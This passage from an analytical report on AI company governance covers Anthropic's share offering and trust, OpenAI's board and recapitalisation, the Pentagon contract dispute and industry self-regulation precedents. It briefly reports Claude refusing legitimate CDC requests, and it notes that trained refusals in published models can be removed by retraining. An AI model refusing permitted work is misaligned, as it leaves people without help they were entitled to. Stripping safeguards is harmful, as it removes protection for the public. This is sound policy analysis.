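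Most reports called Anthropic's share offering the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts SpaceX ahead by including the additional shares SpaceX sold, which brought its total to $86 billion.

Anthropic had told investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, but they still paid more than it had expected to charge. They may have accepted the lost profit or doubted that it would amount to much. Todd Underwood, a former Anthropic engineering leader whom investment managers consulted before the sale, told DT Next that few of their questions were about governance. That fits the second explanation slightly better, although investors who had read the prospectus may not have needed to ask him.

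On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. Zvi found the prospectus more cautious. As he read it, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, but would otherwise slow down only along with the rest of the industry. It also said that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A company can hold both positions if it expects its rivals to slow down too, but it will have to give one up if they do not.

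Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the sale, and about $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within 12 months. Delaying a model's release by three months would not bankrupt it, so its managers could not easily claim they had to release the model.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more power on paper. Until 2025 it controlled the company's for-profit business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him.

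OpenAI's board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

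The investors did not need a formal right to overrule the board, because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs, and without the staff the directors would have controlled very little. The post about Anthropic's trust concludes that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. At the time, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that it could. Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, which makes a repeat less likely. But the company's employees also hold valuable shares and would be just as free to leave.

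Fried thinks that OpenAI's directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while the directors who cared most about safety left, as did several leading safety researchers. One of them, Jan Leike, said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Dismissing Altman did not necessarily cause all this. If the directors were right about him, safety might have become a lower priority anyway, though more slowly and with less publicity.

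### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through its power to appoint every director of the company. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, cannot fill a majority of the company's seven board seats alone.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change on conditions that OpenAI cannot lift by itself. On questions of safety or security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. These conditions go further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors trade safety against revenue.

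The conditions still depend on the directors to recognise safety questions and act on them. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they often supervise themselves. Fried, who says that Altman selected the current board, doubts that its members are any more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if its structure makes its shares hard to sell. That would be a useful test, because the officials would have to decide in public whether to agree.

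During the restructuring, OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried does not think this matters much, given the attorneys general's conditions and the committee's veto. But if directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, the mission's wording on safety matters more than it would in an ordinary company.

### Has either structure stopped a profitable act?

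Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Foundation is known to have blocked a release or training run that managers wanted. Anthropic's managers appear to have decided on its delays themselves. OpenAI did not disclose who ordered its pause in the summer of 2026, so the committee may have played a part, but nothing published shows that it did. OpenAI's board used its power boldly when it dismissed Altman, but that decision was about who should run the company, was reportedly only partly about safety, and did not last.

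Ben & Jerry's is the clearest example of guardians blocking business. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, over Unilever's objections. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and American states sold Unilever shares worth nearly $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

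Fried and Reiter count only three for-profit businesses whose investors have ever accepted guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At each of the first two, the guardians defied the investors once and lost. Three cases are too few for a general rule, and neither defeat was over delaying a dangerous product. But these cases suggest that guardians need allies among the people who can leave, pay or sue.

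Defenders of these structures can fairly reply that a board may deter managers from proposing risky plans. Suppose managers consider ten risky releases, drop three because they expect the trust's directors to object, and get approval for the other seven. Outsiders would see no vetoes, just as they would if the directors had approved all ten. Vetoes are therefore a poor measure of a board's influence. Internal records of plans that managers changed or withdrew after directors raised concerns would be better evidence, but neither company has published any.

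The available public evidence is not encouraging. In February 2026, with its trust already in place, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, the promise that could have cost the company the most. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or even improved it, since Anthropic now needs their approval for some Risk Reports.

A defender could also point to founder control. Amodei and his co-founders have held back products and delayed training, and shareholders who dislike this can no longer remove them. If the founders are unusually careful, this is an advantage over a company whose managers fear the next shareholder vote. But the founders still have reasons to hurry. Founder control does not stop customers from moving to a faster rival, which was the source of the temptation in the game between two firms. Each founder also owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the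 offer price. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, although they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so about $400 million of the loss would be their own.

Founder control will also end eventually. Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could not replace all the directors at once. The trust would then have far more influence. Zvi expects it to govern Anthropic competently but does not consider it an AI safety body. Its trustees would also have had little practice at overruling anyone. While founder control lasts, four of the founders can control most of Anthropic's shareholder votes, so public investors cannot outvote them if they become less careful.

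## Limits built into products and contracts

Boards and founders decide how careful an AI company intends to be, but their decisions affect the public mostly through the company's products and the terms attached to them. A filter or contract clause can stop a customer from misusing a dangerous model. Whether it also restrains the company depends on who can remove it and who would notice if they did.

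### How a hosted model carries limits

Most customers use a frontier model whose weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Every request passes through those computers, which gives the seller several chances to refuse it. For example, the seller could refuse when a bank's security engineer asks for working code to exploit a flaw in the bank's own software.

1. The seller's system checks which account sent the request. For some uses, the seller will have asked for identity documents first.
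2. The account's tier determines which models and functions the engineer can reach.
3. A filter scans the request. If it passes, the model may still refuse because its developer trained it to, and another filter scans the answer.
4. The seller logs the exchange and searches its logs for patterns that no single request reveals, such as thirty new accounts that each ask for one part of an attack.
5. If the seller finds misuse, it can suspend the account. It can also withdraw the model from everyone.

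Sellers need tiers because filters make mistakes. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Each day, the filter would block 95 attacks and about 50,000 honest requests. Loosening the filter for honest users would let more attacks through, but a seller that identifies honest specialists and gives them their own tier can keep the filter strict for everyone else.

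In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's main model, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to allow those requests.

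Anthropic and OpenAI both sold different levels of access to their strongest models in 2026. Anthropic offered one model under two names with different safeguards: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for customers it had vetted. OpenAI used a single name, GPT-6 Astra, but restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to selected users.

unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes the launch of a later version, Mythos 5.2, on an Amazon cloud service for the US government. Public-sector security teams have to pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further conditions before they can use it. Some participants in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts had used an early version to review eight working systems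 in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The same speed would be just as useful to an attacker, which is the reason for restricting access.

Vetting establishes who a customer is but can't show what they will do, and it fails if someone else gains access, as unauthorised users reportedly did with Mythos. Monitoring could catch some of what vetting misses, but only if the seller keeps records. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, and *Beyond Training* notes that customers can get approval to have their content left out of the logs or to have nothing retained. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want that. Zvi lists data retention issues with Fable among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter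 of 2026. If he is right, monitoring can cost a company sales, and the company will hear more readily from customers who benefit from less monitoring than from the strangers whom more monitoring would protect.

Withdrawal is the most powerful of these controls. It worked when Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos earlier in the year, because nobody had a copy to keep using. TechSpot reports that the company released both models under an agreement with the administration in June.

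### Who holds the switch

OpenAI chooses who may use Astra's strongest cyber functions and can add users at any time. Anthropic can likewise loosen the requirements for access to Mythos, or raise the threshold at which a filter blocks a request to Fable. A filter that the seller can turn off is a technical form of self-restraint. Its advantage over a written policy is that outsiders can send test requests to see whether the product still refuses them. But they can test only the tiers they have access to, and they could not see a change in how the seller searches its logs.

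| Arrangement | Who can lift the limit | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted model | The seller | The seller, and outsiders who happen to test for it |
| Filter that a third party verifies | The seller | The third party |
| Refusals trained into a published model | Anyone able to retrain it | Often nobody |
| Limit fixed in a chip | Whoever controls the chip's design or keys | Depends on the design |

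*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026 by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, helps show how much a company can do to control its customers' use of AI without new inventions, a regulator or anyone certifying its work. Fifteen of the paper's twenty measures for governing AI in use rely on technology that large providers already sell. These include all seven ways of enforcing a limit, such as filters, access controls, usage caps and an off switch, and four of the six ways of monitoring.

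It is much harder to prove this to an outsider. Ansari rates four of seven verification measures as ready, but all four rely on evidence from the company itself. The company can sign its own records of what an AI agent did, report the results of its own tests, log which sources an answer drew on, or display the model's reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The other three measures would offer stronger proof but are not yet ready for this use.

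The method closest to being ready uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip. When the enclave loads a program, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code and adds a signature that the company running the model cannot forge. An outside verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved. If the filter runs inside the enclave, removing it changes the fingerprint. Ansari thinks providers could offer this for AI models within two or three years, and attributes the delay to their product decisions rather than to missing technology. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and hardware certificates attached to each answer, are perhaps five to ten years away.

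Even a perfect enclave would show only that the approved code had run. Someone still has to decide whether the code is good enough to approve, and if the seller decides, the fingerprint proves only that the seller ran the code it had approved.

Ansari also assessed each measure against four kinds of adversary at three levels of skill. The adversaries were the model's developer, the company that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains or extends it. Filtering the model's output was adequate in two of the twelve combinations, partly effective in five and inadequate in five. No measure was adequate when the company running the model had a state's resources and wanted to cheat. A second person rated seven of the measures for readiness, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two. The ratings suggest that existing controls suit a cooperative seller facing ordinary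 users, which is the case that threatens the public least.

### Published weights and hardware limits

Some developers, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, have published the weights of models so that anyone can download and run them. The account check, the log and the off switch run on the seller's computers, so they don't apply to a copy that a user runs at home. Only the refusals that the developer trained into the model remain, and a user can remove those with a little more training. If the user runs the altered copy on a commercial cloud service, the cloud company can still identify the customer and keep records.

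Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a hosted model, its developer can tighten a filter the same day. If the weights are published, the developer can release a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one.

A published model can also become more capable after its release. Ansari gives the example of a capability that might need 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training if the model answers at once, but only a hundredth as many (10<sup>24</sup>) if the user lets it reason for longer or make repeated attempts. Each use would then take more computing. Other people can also attach tools to the model or compress it to run on cheaper machines. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has only one chance to judge what strangers will be able to do with the model later.

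There are still serious arguments for publishing such a model. Outside researchers can study it directly, and its users do not depend on a company that may raise prices or cut them off. These benefits and the danger both arise because nobody can take the model back.

If a model can run anywhere, limits can still be built into the equipment it runs on. A chip could be designed to run very large jobs only with a valid licence. This would count as institutional design because the model's developer could not lift the limit. But the chip's maker or a government might control the licences, which would give it a great deal of power over everyone who used the chip. Ansari cites an argument that restricting published models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. As models become small enough to run on consumer machines, however, limits on specialised chips will apply to fewer of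 them.

### What terms of use can do

A contract can forbid uses that no filter can detect. A filter might block instructions for making a weapon, but it cannot distinguish a summary of a thousand people's movements meant for a transport planner from one meant for a secret police force. The seller can forbid the second purpose in its terms of use, which the customer must accept to use the service. If the customer breaks the terms, the seller can suspend the account, end the contract or sue.

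How well this works depends mostly on detecting violations, as with the penalties in the game between two firms. Even a ruinous penalty won't deter customers from misusing the model if the seller never sees how they use it.

A contractual limit works only if the seller is willing to enforce it, which may mean giving up revenue. People harmed by a breach usually cannot enforce the contract themselves, because they are not parties to it. For example, someone under unlawful surveillance might have other claims against the government, but would not normally have one under a software company's terms of use.

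Under its arrangement with the US Defense Department, Anthropic had little ability to detect violations of its usage limits. The Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Department's requests and could not alter a model or shut it down after handing it over. A monitoring tool gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene. The court described the limits on what the Department could do with Claude Gov as "purely contractual".

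### The dispute over two restrictions

Anthropic's terms for the Department were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the Department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department had not treated these restrictions as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

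That autumn the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but refused to drop those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

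On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Department's wording. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later observed that the two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

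Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Both gave the Department up to six months to find a replacement.

The formal case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after the announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner" in the press. He also said that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. In later evidence, he traced this claim to a meeting about how the Department might get an exception to one of the two restrictions. On 4 March,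 the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close".

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In California, Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other, saying it would not lightly interfere with how the Department secured AI during an active military conflict.

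On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government no longer relied mainly on the supposed back door into Claude and had conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI systems whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

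| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Section 4713, from the 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all term for the conduct | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for criticism | The cause was the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy |
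| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion from Defense Department work stands |

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters for every technical safeguard. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they thought intentions irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in dissent that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law, it should likewise be limited to deception or subversion.

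The two courts also focused on different stages of the product's life. Lin stressed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions once the Department had the model. The D.C. Circuit considered the period before delivery, when Anthropic could train refusals into that model or its successor. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that no longer controls the copy it sold can still influence the next one.

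Neither ruling gave either side everything it wanted. According to MeriTalk, Lin left the Department free to change supplier by lawful means. She also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products. Her permanent injunction and the exclusion under the 2018 law both remain in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the whole federal government. Officials had set an October deadline for moving all classified AI work off Anthropic, according to the headline of Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

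On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

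### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Department within hours of the break. In a statement of principles on 8 July, it said its defence contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems and for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On their face, these terms are at least as strict as those the Department would not accept from Anthropic.

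There are several possible explanations. OpenAI's clauses may forbid only what the law or the Department's own policy already forbids, in which case they are compatible with "any lawful use" and add little to it. The Department may have kept the right to decide what counts as mass surveillance. Or it may have objected to Anthropic more than to the restrictions, which would fit Lin's finding of retaliation. OpenAI also said that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which suggests that it was more willing than Anthropic to let the government make the final decision.

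Amodei gave a harsher explanation in a leaked memo to his staff, dismissing the safety arrangements OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Department as "safety theater". He was hardly neutral, since he was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the customer. But the summary OpenAI published is not enough to show that he was wrong, because two contracts that both ban "mass surveillance" can differ greatly if one lets the supplier end the service over a disputed use and the other lets the user define the term.

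### When the customer is the state

An ordinary company that dislikes a supplier's terms buys from someone else. The Defense Department could have done the same, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Unlike an ordinary company, though, the department could also punish the supplier for refusing. It could threaten to compel Anthropic to hand over the product, and it tried to scare away other customers who had no part in the dispute. The courts removed the broadest of these punishments, but only after Anthropic had fought for months under the threat of large losses.

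In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) presents the government's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says military operations become uncertain if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a strong point about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over Amodei. It is less persuasive as a defence of the penalties, because ending the contract would have removed the uncertainty.

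Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling would discourage safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". *National Law Review* suggests that the government could now designate a software company a supply-chain risk simply because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. If that reading is right, the ability to shut off a hosted model, which makes the model safer, could become grounds for excluding its supplier, and suppliers would have a reason to hand over models they cannot control.

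The case reflects well on Anthropic as a test of whether it keeps a promise under pressure. The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue, so keeping the two restrictions was fairly cheap at first. By the end of February it was no longer cheap, and Anthropic still kept them. That same week it withdrew its pause commitment, which suggests that how much the company would give up for safety depended on the promise. Refusing two uses left it free to compete everywhere else, while a pause could have lost it its place among the leading developers. The feared losses also proved bearable. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since its exclusion.

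Keeping the terms achieved less for the public. Anthropic prevented two uses of Claude by the Department but lost the Department as a customer. Whether the Department now uses another company's model for the same purposes depends on that company's contract and on the law. A supplier's refusal protects people only if the alternatives are worse or carry similar limits, and a customer with several suppliers can choose the one that sets the fewest limits.

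### Contracts that reward speed

AI companies also sign contracts as buyers, and these can make restraint harder. Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article on Anthropic's draft prospectus, which reports that the company owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it cannot cancel. This includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage", and up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips that it will rent from the smaller companies Nscale and Lambda. Zvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion, which presumably includes commitments that the newspaper left out.

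Committing to a fixed computing bill can make it more expensive for a company to delay a model. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a month and need $7 million of computing to serve its customers. If the company pays only for the computing it uses, a one-month delay loses $3 million of profit. If it has already promised to pay the $7 million and has no other use for the machines, the same delay loses $10 million, more than three times as much, even though the safety case for waiting is the same.

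Anthropic's computing commitments are large even for a company of its size. It had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, while the computing payments due within 12 months come to about $70 billion. It can meet them from its cash for a while, but in the long run the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. If managers decide in 2028 that the technology has become too dangerous, the company will still owe what it promised in 2026.

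Companies can resist this pressure. Machines that are not training a new model can serve existing customers or run safety research, so a delay need not waste all the money committed to them. Anthropic went ahead with its autumn delay despite these commitments. But a short delay is easier to absorb than a long one that leaves the company without a competitive product.

Buyers and suppliers could add a clause to these contracts that suspends part of the payments, or lets the buyer resell its capacity, for as long as an outside assessor considers a model unsafe to train or release. The supplier would charge for taking on that risk, and the buyer would have to pay long before it knew whether it would need the clause.

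## What chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis show

Filters, contracts and boards restrain one company at a time. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities and DNA suppliers have tried to restrain their whole industries by setting common standards through associations they run themselves. Companies in each industry had reason to fear that one firm's disaster would hurt them all. The associations differed in who checked members' work and what happened to members that fell short of the standards.

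### Chemicals: a standard that nobody checked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry as a whole fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to adopt it.

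Members promised to follow ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which described what a company should do but not what it should achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but the association had never expelled one.

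It was reasonable to expect this to work anyway, because executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers and companies that meet regularly can teach each other cheaper ways to cut pollution. Both effects should improve the worst performers most.

But a membership program can also attract heavy polluters if nobody checks its members. Suppose that membership costs $500,000 a year and makes inspectors, activists and courts a little less suspicious. This saves a clean company, which they had little reason to suspect, $200,000 a year, and saves a heavy polluter $1 million. Only the polluter gains by joining, and once it has joined, it is under less pressure to clean up.

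King and Lenox looked for both effects in the US government's register of toxic emissions, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

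Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With that test, they could estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so the result neither confirms nor rules out that the programme slowed its members' improvement.

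Members did clean up, since the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than two among members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew attention to companies that had not joined. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

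Another problem with the comparison is that the firms that joined Responsible Care may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut, in which case they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined it, using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used conditions at a firm's other plants, which could make the firm more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there, joining costs Dow less overall, but that pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana.

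They found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The method assumes that what happens at one plant does not affect another. The estimate would make the programme look better than it was if cleaner techniques spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse than it was if Dow moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana.

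The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants and mostly found no average effect on pollution per employee, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution. But neither they nor King and Lenox found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

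In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year.

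Responsible Care could plausibly reduce accidents but not pollution because the harm falls on different people. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own staff and makes the news. Routine emissions reach neighbours, who may never learn where they came from. On this reading, the programme helped companies do what already served their interests and did little about harm to others. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

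A voluntary programme can also protect an industry from regulation. According to the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the chemical association used real environmental improvements to discourage new rules that would have raised its members' costs. If those rules would have cut pollution further, comparing members with non-members cannot measure the benefit the public lost.

### What certification changed

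By 2002 the programme had become somewhat less useful. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The association decided to make outside certification compulsory. Accredited auditors began work in 2005, every member had to pass by the end of 2007, and certificates had to be renewed every three years.

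Critics had asked for third-party certification, but it made little measurable difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other plants. They found no discernible average effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found the same result. These findings do not rule out a small benefit, but they do not support the hope that auditors would transform the programme.

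Much of this is probably because the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking progress, not that its emissions were low. A company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was excellent. Yet the certificate was modelled on ISO 14001, an international management standard, and Vidovic and colleagues note that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001 found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. So audits of management systems can help in some settings. By 2005, US law already covered most of Responsible Care's requirements, so certification may have had less to add.

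King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have helped bring about certification, but the later measurements do not show that certification made plants cleaner or safer.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

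The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the owners of every other American reactor. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the classic account of what followed, draws on well over one hundred interviews. The owners were hostages in the sense that an accident at one company's plant could close the plants of all the others.

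The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a model for the oil industry, gives the fullest description of its methods. The commission's figures date from about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. An inspection worked as follows.

1. Every two years INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that visit only.
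2. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it watched staff handle simulated emergencies. It then took a week or two to write and review its findings.
3. INPO graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 led to a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the owners of sites with a 1.
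5. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could view the grades and charged well-run sites less.

The insurer attached financial consequences to the grades. It covered damage to the plants, while a federal law capped what owners might owe to the public. The insurer also required every policyholder to belong to INPO or show that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, an option no utility had ever tried. A company therefore couldn't leave INPO without putting its insurance at risk.

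INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to a presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more power. That power was tested at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including operators asleep at work. In 1988, after the plant had shut down, INPO helped get the utility's leaders dismissed. The case showed that INPO could help remove a large company's management, but also that bad managers could ignore it for more than three years.

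INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO met the agency four times a year and warned it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and record that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the agency, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition among them. This meant a utility could spend more on safety than its neighbour without losing customers to it.

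### How much credit INPO deserves

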